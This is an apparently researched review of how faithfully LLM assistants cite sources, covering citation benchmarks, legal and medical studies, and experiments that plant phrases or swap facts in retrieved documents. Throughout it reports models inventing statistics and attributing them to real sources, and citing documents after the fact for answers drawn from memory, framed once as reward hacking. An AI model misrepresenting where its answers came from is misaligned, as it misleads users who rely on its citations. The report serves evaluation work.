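The larger is AuthorityBench, by Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. It contains 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each presents a true or false claim with the author, venue and year of a real or invented publication. Khurana and colleagues compared seven models' responses to these prompts with their responses to the same claims without citations.

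Citations reportedly raised the overall hallucination rate in every model. Most surprisingly, models were more likely to deny a true claim when it came with an invented citation. For GPT 5.4 mini, the error rate on true claims rose by 19.6 percentage points to 37.3%.

Khurana and colleagues call true claims with invented citations the worst condition in every model, but their tables show higher error rates for false claims with no citation in two of the seven. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.14% of true claims with invented citations and on 42.24% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 16.28% and 19.40%. The narrower finding that invented citations increase errors on true claims still holds for both models, with an increase of a little over three points in each.

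The results for false claims also complicate the idea that models simply defer to authority, because invented citations made Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini *less* likely to go along with them. A simpler explanation for these three models is that a doubtful citation makes them less likely to accept the claim it accompanies, even when that claim is true.

FalseCite, the other benchmark, uses only false claims. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "Researchers from..." that falsely attributed the claims to a real organization or publication. When they chose the source at random, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate rose from 23.97% to 63.62%, Mistral-7B's from 34.56% to 53.28%, and Falcon-7B's from 62.45% to 77.91%.

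The judge, GPT-4.1, had no internet access, so it couldn't check whether a source had published a claim. It was right 75.2% of the time on a separate hallucination test. Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim and ignore the citation, but it still marked some responses as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. This may explain part of the increase, particularly for the randomly chosen sources.

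Khurana and colleagues write that their result has a direct implication for RAG systems, but the implication is narrow. Office messages often mention authorities. A colleague might have written, "According to the legal team, Harbor renews June 30," and a model could give that phrase too much weight or distrust it for no good reason. Neither benchmark shows what happens when a model is given the signed contract and has to cite the clause it used.

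### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would keep the model, the questions and the retrieved records fixed, and change only the instruction. The records would have the same numbers and the same order in every prompt, which avoids the formatting difference in the study by Long and colleagues. Four prompts would be enough:

- The plain prompt tells the model to use only the records and to say when they don't contain the answer.
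- The citation prompt adds an instruction to cite the supporting record after each claim.
- The checking prompt replaces that instruction with a request to compare each claim with the records, without writing any markers.
- The length prompt asks for answers about as long as those from the citation prompt, again without markers.

The checking prompt matters because citing may help only by drawing the model's attention to the records. If the checking prompt works just as well, the markers don't improve accuracy, and the argument for including them depends on how readers use them.

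A model that has to cite may write more and so have more chances to invent something. The length prompt controls for this. It is borrowed from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which used a similar control with questions asking for academic citations. That study gave models no documents, so its results wouldn't settle the workplace question, but its design is worth copying. The researchers also committed in advance to how they would report each possible outcome, including one that went against their hypothesis.

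About half of the questions should have no answer in the records. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) creates this split by running each question once with a document that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. A harder, more realistic workplace version could use a contract that states the price increase, then the same contract with only that clause removed. The second version is still an official document about Harbor's renewal, so the model might invent the missing increase.

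Before anyone scores the answers, software should remove the citation markers and phrases such as "according to record 2". Otherwise, the scorers will know which prompt produced each answer. They also need to see the complete records. In the first analysis in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the judge saw shortened passages for one of two systems, and that system appeared to do much worse. When the judge saw the full passages, 57 of 132 verdicts changed and the ranking reversed.

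The main result would be the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. The researchers would also need to report how many of the needed facts each answer included, how many answerable questions the model refused under each prompt, and how many claims each answer contained. To compare the facts included, they could borrow the correctness ratio from *LongCite* (2024), which divides correctness with citations by correctness without them. A ratio of 90%, for example, would mean that citing reduced correctness by a tenth.

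Reporting results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions would show where any drop in fabrication came from. If citations reduced fabrication only on unanswerable questions, the gain would come from the model refusing more often. That would still be useful, but a company might get the same benefit from a better instruction to abstain. If the model also fabricated less on answerable questions, without refusing more or leaving out more facts, its answers would be better supported.

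Giving every prompt the same questions keeps the test to a manageable size. Suppose 7% of questions produce a fabrication only with the plain prompt, 3% only with the citation prompt, and 5% with both, for totals of 12% with the plain prompt and 8% with the citation prompt. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 500 questions. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each model, since the results from Long and colleagues suggest that the effect can change direction between models.

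A first version of the experiment could use HERB, Salesforce's simulated software business, which already has hundreds of answerable and unanswerable questions, so nobody would have to expose confidential records. The main expense would be labor, because people would have to check 2,000 answers per model if 500 questions were each run with four prompts. A company could then repeat the most informative comparison, between the plain prompt and the citation prompt, on questions from its own logs.

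## How often does a cited source support the sentence beside it?

A cited source often doesn't support the sentence beside it. In recent tests on web research and medical questions, the best systems had support for roughly 70% to 80% of their claims, and many had support for half or fewer. In a 2023 test by Gao and colleagues, people judged that the citations fully supported 74.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. That test was easier because it supplied the passages, while most newer tests make the model find its own sources on the web.

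None of these tests used a company's own records. They also count different things, and some of their judges were probably too strict.

### Working links, unsupported claims

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published the broadest comparison of models. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, and each model searched the web and wrote a report with inline citations. Software opened every link, and a judge model checked whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it contained the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The researchers calibrated the factual check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

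| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

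For all 11 proprietary models, links worked more than 94% of the time and cited pages were relevant more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claims beside them 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who glances at a linked page will therefore usually see the right subject, which is reassuring but weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. None of the tests in this section cover models released since mid-2026, and given these drops, it would be risky to assume that those models have solved the problem.

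The scores may be too low, however. For the topic check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether the factual check had the same limit. If it did, the judge would have rejected any claim whose evidence came after the cutoff. With Harbor's forty-page contract, the judge would have received only about the first two pages and rejected a correct citation to a notice clause on page 20.

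A strict judge could lower the scores even if it read the whole page. In the tests by Leung and colleagues, every judge rejected at least 18% of the claims that the sources supported. If a judge rejected 18% of supported claims and accepted 5% of unsupported ones, Claude Opus 4.5's reported 77% would correspond to a true rate of about 93%, and GPT-5.4's reported 48% to about 55%. Judge error could explain most of the shortfall from 100% for Claude Opus 4.5, but not for GPT-5.4.

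### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

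Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. In their view, a model given many passages still picks relevant sources but mixes up which facts came from which source.

That explanation is plausible, but other things also change with search depth. A model that searches more may read longer documents and take facts from deep inside them, beyond what a judge with a 5,000-character limit would see. It may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support fully. The starting points are uncertain too, because the paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment. The smallest sample that produces exactly 78.6% is 14 claims, which would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

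A report with a lower support rate can also be more useful. A report with 100 claims and 58% support contains 58 supported claims, while one with ten claims and 80% support contains eight. But the reader of the longer report has to find the 42 unsupported claims.

For most office questions, the top of the table matters more than the bottom. Microsoft's agentic search averaged fewer than five tool calls per question. Between two and ten calls, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 6 points and GPT-5.4 lost 33, so the drop from a few extra searches seems to depend heavily on the model. Extra searches also helped Microsoft's agent find the right documents. A company that adds agentic search would be wise to measure both citation support and correct answers, since one could fall while the other rises.

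### What happens when a system merges its sources

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) provides more direct evidence about mixing up facts. The researchers examined three open-source research systems in which some AI agents summarize web pages, others combine the summaries into research notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They checked each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received, so they could see where an error began.

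Agents that summarized one document at a time did fairly well, with mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in a system called MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model. In the third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes made them in 70.8%. These mistakes include lost citations as well as invented facts. The systems used different models, which probably explains part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the mistakes start when agents combine documents.

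The final reports also show why a low support score doesn't necessarily mean a lot of fabrication. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall, then sorted the failures by cause. Multiplying the share of sentences that failed by the share of failures that were hallucinations gives a rough estimate of the share of sentences that were fabricated.

| System | Sentences their citations supported | Errors that were hallucinations | Fabricated sentences, estimated |
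|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent's citations supported only half as many sentences as AI-Q's, but MS-Agent probably fabricated less. Its score was low partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources.

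The estimates are rough. They rest on 20 research questions per system, and AI-Q's recall was 64.5% on a larger set of 50. The judge, GPT-5 mini, chose the same error label as people for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Still, the difference between MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit is far too large for these problems to explain. A workplace vendor that reports poor citation recall should be able to say whether its assistant loses track of sources or makes things up, since the remedies differ.

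### Difficult questions and follow-up questions

Some of the doubts about the judge in the 14-model comparison don't apply to *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark from February 2026 (Fan, Delsad and colleagues). It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked the tested model two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every question included an instruction to cite sources inline.

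The judge could fetch the full text of a cited source, including PDFs, and read the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words. In a sample of more than 120 claims, its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched people's verdicts 87.9% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search averaged 38.2%. These averages include programming questions, where the judge looked for nonexistent software packages and functions instead of checking citations. Excluding programming questions, the rates with web search are 30.6% for Claude and 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

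About three in ten of the best system's cited claims failed even when the judge could look beyond the start of each source, so truncation probably doesn't explain all the failures in the other web tests. But Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, often about little-known papers and guidelines. An employee's question about a renewal date is much easier. The rate also covers only cited claims, so it excludes any uncited fabrications.

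For research questions, the researchers counted bad references separately from unsupported content. A claim could fail on both counts.

| Model | Web search | Bad reference | Content the source didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

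With search, the models nearly always found a real source, but GPT-5.2 still made unsupported claims about half the time. One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. A model could find the right paper, read its title and a short extract, and then guess at the details. For example, one model cited a real paper for the claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

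An office assistant could fail in the same way if its search returns only a short excerpt of a contract and the model writes about clauses outside that excerpt. Microsoft's agent can open the full document, which should help if the model does so.

In the subjects that required citations, the error rate also tended to rise over a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, probably because the model relied on its own earlier text. In a Slack thread, an assistant that cited the old chat message for Harbor's renewal date could cite it again when someone asks about the notice deadline. Starting a new thread may be safer than following up on a doubtful answer in the same one.

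### When experts read the sources

Legal research is a useful comparison because the tools search a fixed professional collection and experts can check the results. Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial products 202 questions and scored the answers by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, a second grader agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on 33%. Each answer was scored as a whole, so one false statement was enough to fail a long response. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, twice as long as Practical Law's, so they had more places where an error could occur.

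Incomplete answers lower a tool's overall hallucination rate, which makes Practical Law look as reliable as Lexis+ AI. Practical Law's answers were incomplete 62% of the time, meaning that it declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Nearly half of its other answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 45% for Westlaw on the same measure.

The errors themselves are more informative for a workplace than the percentages, which come from old products. Many of the citations led to the right case, but the tool had misread it:

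- Westlaw stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has had part of the money returned. It cited *Robers v. United States*, where the Supreme Court held the opposite.
- Westlaw also stated that a court had recognized players' full rights to the digital content they created in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.
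- Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the very case that had overturned it.

A reader would need to understand each case to notice these errors. Searching the cited page for a few words from the answer could make things worse, because the reader would find them and might wrongly conclude that the page supports the answer.

Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the text and left out cases that its own system had flagged as bad law. If so, the filter removed the link that would have exposed the error but left the error in the answer. A workplace assistant could have the same problem if it hides links to archived files but still lets the model read them. The sentence about June 30 would then appear without a citation, so the employee couldn't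 check it against the old message.

The best-known measurements in medicine come from *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used a system called SourceCheckup to test five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 judged whether the sources supported each statement, and it agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time. The test was lenient in that a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence.

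GPT-4 with web search did best. Its sources supported 69.4% of its statements and fully supported 54.3% of its answers. Doctors reviewed 110 statements the judge had rejected and confirmed that 105 had no support. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for GPT-4o with web search on a different set of questions. About 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

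The 2024 figures understate how well the model used sources. More than 20% of its answers gave no sources, although the prompt asked for them. If those answers were about as long as the others, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements. About 87% of statements in the answers with sources would then have had support. Only 4% of the model's working links supported nothing in the answer. The usual problem was that the model cited a relevant source but added statements from elsewhere.

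How often the sources supported the answer depended heavily on the kind of question. GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of those based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. One web page could often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and needed several sources. Among workplace questions, "When does the Harbor contract renew?" resembles the Mayo Clinic kind, while "Are we going to have a problem with any of our warehouses this year?" is much closer to the Reddit kind.

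### Which errors would turn up in an office

Misreadings should occur in workplace assistants too, because they happen after the search has found a relevant source. The Second Life error came from confusing a party's announcement with a court's decision. Chat may make similar errors more common, because office threads contain many proposals that nobody accepted. If a manager writes "What if we moved the renewal to December?" and the assistant cites that message as evidence of a December renewal, the link will lead to a real message about the right contract, but the message won't support the claim.

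A citation can also fail because the source covers something similar to the subject of the sentence but not the same. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, citing a source that discussed only another type. If a company has separate storage and transport contracts with Harbor, an assistant could give the notice period from one contract when asked about the other.

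Workplace assistants will probably also merge facts from different records. An assistant might combine the June 30 date from the chat message with the 60-day notice period from the new contract and tell the employee to give notice by May 1. Both facts appear in real records, but no record supports combining them. This error is probably rarer for simple questions that the model can answer from one document.

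Wrong versions are probably a bigger danger in an office than on the web. Courts publish their decisions and legal databases flag cases that were later overruled, yet the legal tools still made this mistake. Most companies have no such flags for their files. A model can also make an error when it cites the right file. If the signed Harbor contract mentions that the previous agreement renewed on June 30, a model could report that date as current and cite the new contract for it. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated academic projects, includes stale and conflicting evidence in its tasks across Slack, Google Docs and code, so it should be useful for studying these errors.

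The little evidence from company settings also shows that citations often fail to support the text beside them. Employees in the Bloomberg pilot described by Kabra and colleagues frequently encountered incorrect citations and unsupported claims. *DRBench* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, tested agents on writing cited reports from the web and simulated company chats, emails and files. The agents often cited irrelevant evidence. Amazon's shopping assistant also cites from a supplied collection, and 71% of its citations passed a strict test. A private collection is therefore unlikely to remove the problem, but these results don't give a rate that a company could assume for its own assistant.

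Invented and dead web links are the main exception. Rao and colleagues found that research agents, which search in many steps, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. Some of these addresses may have existed, because a real page that the Wayback Machine never saved would count as invented. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, and most of OpenAI's broken links led to pages that had once existed.

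Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems make up web addresses by combining parts of real ones. OpenAI's agent is allowed to cite only pages it has visited. A workplace assistant that cites numbered records has a similar built-in restriction, and its software can catch any number that doesn't match a record.

Broken links are also less of a problem inside a company. In a separate test by Rao and colleagues, 8.2% of 168,021 cited web addresses failed to open, partly because websites move or delete pages. A company controls its own files and can keep track of them when they move. Some links will still fail because someone deleted a message or changed the permissions on a folder. Employees will notice when a link doesn't open, but they can't tell from a working link that the assistant misread the contract it leads to.

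## Did the cited source shape the answer?

The cited source does not always shape the answer. A model can write a sentence from memory, or from one record, and then cite another record that happens to agree. This citation passes every test of support because the cited record does back the sentence. Published rates for this behavior range from about 1% to 57%, mostly because researchers counted different things. For facts that exist only in a company's own records, answering from memory is probably a small risk, and citing the wrong one of two similar records is a bigger one.

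### Supporting a sentence and producing it

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. They call it post-rationalization when a model takes its answer from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

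Suppose an employee asks how much notice the company must give Harbor. The assistant answers "60 days" and cites the signed contract. It could have got there in several ways:

- It read the notice clause in the signed contract.
- It read the identical clause in the December draft, then cited the contract.
- It wrote "60 days" because that period is common in the contracts it saw in training, then cited a contract that agreed.

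The sentence and the link are the same in each case, and an employee who opens the contract will find "60 days", but the citation is faithful only in the first case.

### What the 57% counts

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages each, citing passages for short phrases in its answers.
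2. The researchers took one cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, and added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. The model answered the question again with the doctored passage among its sources.
4. If the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the doctored passage for it.

In one trial, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model named Carl Weathers again and cited the Nixon passage alongside its two original sources.

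| Passage that received the phrase | Trials | Phrase reappeared | Doctored passage cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The 57% is therefore 273 of 476 rigged trials. The paper's abstract describes it more broadly as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which sounds like more than half of the citations in ordinary answers. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) also reports it as a share of citations, but notes that the top of the range comes from a condition designed to provoke the behavior. The experiment didn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

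The trials may also have a more innocent explanation. The edited passage does contain the phrase, and a relevant passage with the right name added may come close to supporting the answer. Wallat and colleagues checked this by giving the model only the edited passage. In the 273 cases behind the headline figure, the model produced the phrase 57 times, compared with 111 times when it received all the sources it had originally cited. Most of the edited passages probably didn't contain the claim, but some may have.

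The experiment does show that a few matching words can get a source cited. To test this in an office setting, researchers could add "September 30" to a message about Harbor's parking spaces and check whether the assistant cites that message for the renewal date.

### Lower rates from tighter tests

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the doctored passage had to replace the original one. They kept the trials in which the planted words didn't reappear. The citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of trials on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

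In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages. They acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might be following that instruction when it cites one that now contains the words. They didn't check by hand how often that explanation fits.

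They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did 3 points worse on the web-page questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The rewards didn't depend on citations, so a model could get the full reward for a correct answer that cited the wrong source.

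Abbas and colleagues changed a fact in the passages instead of planting a phrase. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the new answer contained the false number, the model must have used the passages. If it contained the original, that number must have come from the model's memory. For example, when the passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited them. But when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it answered "June 29, 1967".

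| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers that still carried a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources for remembered answers about as often as for answers they had read. Readers therefore can't tell which answers came from memory by looking for missing citations.

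The rates depend on how believable the false number is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for the 14B version. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably correct, so the smaller changes are the better guide to office use, where a notice period might change from 60 days to 90.

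The first attempt also left the passages' titles unedited. A model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title and give the right year without remembering anything. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. A company running the same test on its own records would also have to change file names and headings.

### What happens inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for the causes of bad citations in the model's internal calculations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only when using it. The study then copied internal values from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

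Matching names between the question and the document mattered a great deal. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the early layers seemed to mark "Uganda" as a word that also appeared in the document. Copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer itself mattered less than the researchers had expected.

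They then adjusted the components that influenced citing:

- Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Weakening them to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.
- On 6,808 questions that required several documents, strengthening them raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

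The first two results suggest that citing is at least partly separate from answering, since the researchers could change one with little effect on the other. They didn't map how the model produces its answers, though, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The 2.4% is a concern for offices, where an assistant nearly always has several documents to choose from. If every retrieved file mentions Harbor, matching the name won't help the model pick the right one.

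Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried to detect bad citations from internal signals as the model wrote them. They had two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, write long reports from up to 15 documents. For each citation, FACTUM measures four things:

- how closely the model's internal state matches the source text it is attending to
- how much attention goes to the very first token, which may help the model combine information
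- how strongly the layers that store learned knowledge change the model's state
- whether those layers and the attention layers push in the same direction

Correct citations showed more use of the model's stored knowledge than incorrect ones. Dassen and colleagues think that stored knowledge often helps to confirm what the model has read. A detector that treated every sign of stored knowledge as a fault would therefore flag many correct citations.

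FACTUM beat earlier methods of its kind but is still too inaccurate to use as a filter. On the 8B model, about 19 of every 100 citations were wrong. FACTUM's best version would flag roughly 39, but only 13 of the flagged citations would be wrong. FACTUM is designed to detect citations that fail to support their sentence, so it doesn't directly test whether the model used the source.

These studies give little evidence of how often large models cite unfaithfully. In the 3B model, correct citations went with closer agreement between the two kinds of layers, but in FACTUM's best detector for the 8B model, correct citations went with less agreement. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answers included both the false number and an objection to it, which almost never happened with the smaller versions. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and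 added that the source might contain an error. A larger model may remember more facts and also be better at detecting conflicts, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger in current models.

Outside researchers can't see inside the leading commercial models, so they can't repeat the internal experiments on them. But any company can test its own assistant by planting phrases or swapping facts in the documents and asking again.

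### Tracing an answer back to its sources

If removing the signed contract from the prompt cuts the chance that the model writes "60 days" from 90% to 20%, the contract influenced the answer. But this test takes an extra run for every source, so it requires many runs when the sources are individual sentences.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed by removing random groups of sources. After each removal, it records how likely the model is to give its original answer. It then fits a simple formula that gives each source a weight, and the largest weights identify the sources that mattered. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs such estimates need.

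Unlike a support check, this kind of tracing can show which source led to a wrong answer. If the assistant misreads the notice clause and answers "16 days", a support check finds no record that backs the answer, but tracing would point to the misread clause.

Qi and colleagues developed MIRAGE, a method that uses a model's internal signals to identify which retrieved documents shaped its answer. It first compares the probability of each word in the answer with and without the documents and selects the words whose probability changed most. It then calculates which words in the documents most influenced the selected words, and cites the documents that contain those influential words. In its better settings, MIRAGE agreed with human labels on 83% to 87% of short answers in five languages, about as often as an entailment judge that worked from English translations.

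In one example about library alarms, the model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can *prevent* false alarms, and cited a document that only describes using a code to stop the siren once it has started. An entailment judge accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found that no document had much influence on the sentence.

Removal methods can miss a record's influence when its content is duplicated elsewhere, as with the draft's notice clause, and the model's memory can act as another copy. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared the sources that four tracing methods ranked highest before and after a model was trained on related material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A low score for a document can therefore mean that it was irrelevant or that the model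 had already learned its contents.

Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods on their swapped-fact answers. ContextCite did no better than chance at distinguishing answers that came from the model's training from answers that came from the documents. The best method compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms at every setting they tried. It mostly detected whether the model could produce the answer without the documents, and models that can do this often follow the documents anyway.

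Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, had more success with a small classifier that uses a model's internal state to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context it was given. The classifier scored up to 0.96 out of 1. But they built their examples so that only one of the two could supply the answer, and the hard case for an office assistant is an answer that both could have supplied.

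### Why not settle for support?

A reader could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter whether the cited source shaped the answer, as long as the source supports it. If the signed contract gives a notice period of 60 days, then an answer of 60 days is right, and the employee can prove it. A colleague might likewise remember the notice period, open the contract to confirm it and send the link, and nobody would call that dishonest.

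But the colleague would notice if the contract specified 90 days. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested sometimes answered with a number from memory and cited passages that gave a different one. A model that cites from memory may skip the comparison with the source that makes the colleague's link trustworthy.

This can stay hidden until a document changes. Suppose the two companies amend the contract next year to raise the notice period to 90 days. An assistant that relies on the contract will change its answer. One that was writing "60 days" from memory, or from the old draft, may still write "60 days" and link to the amended contract. Its earlier test scores would not have revealed the problem, because every source agreed at the time.

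At that point the error becomes an ordinary failure of support, which an employee who reads the clause will catch but software may not. Abbas and colleagues ran four entailment models on their altered passages, and all four did about as well as guessing at separating answers the model remembered from answers it read. They argue that support checks can't detect the problem even in principle, because the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true when memory and the document match, but in their test the remembered number no longer appeared in any passage, so a good judge should have rejected those citations. The small entailment models probably missed the changed numbers. A larger judge instructed to compare every figure and date might do better.

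Support is enough for a single answer that someone will check. Faithfulness matters more to whoever maintains the assistant, because it helps predict whether answers will stay current as the records change and can show which record to fix. If the assistant says Harbor renews on October 31 and cites the signed contract, but the company traces the date to the leftover draft, it knows to archive that draft.

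### Are private facts safer?

A model can't answer from memory about a contract it has never seen. Abbas and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. They checked which questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer without any passages. When the passages said something else, 13.2% of its answers came from memory for the 220 questions it could answer without them, compared with 2.9%, or six answers, for the 205 it couldn't. The study used public questions and one small model, but the direction of the result should hold for Harbor's renewal date. Without the records, the model could only guess the date, and a guess would rarely match the contract.

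A model may still answer from memory instead of the cited source when a company's facts resemble public ones. Sixty days' notice, payment within 30 days and a yearly increase of 5% are all common enough for a model to guess, and a guess that is often right is hard to catch in testing. For software, Trinh and colleagues give the example of `df.append()`, a command that works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. A model may have learned instructions for several versions, while the company's own guide covers only the one it uses. Old press releases and published policies could cause similar errors. So could training a model on the company's documents, because it would memorize private facts that later go out of date.

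Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should cite "model memory" when it uses what it learned in training. That would be useful for a software question, where general knowledge is often welcome. For a contract term, an employee who saw the label would know to look the term up. But the label would only be as reliable as the model's ability to report where its answer came from, and these experiments give little reason to trust that ability.

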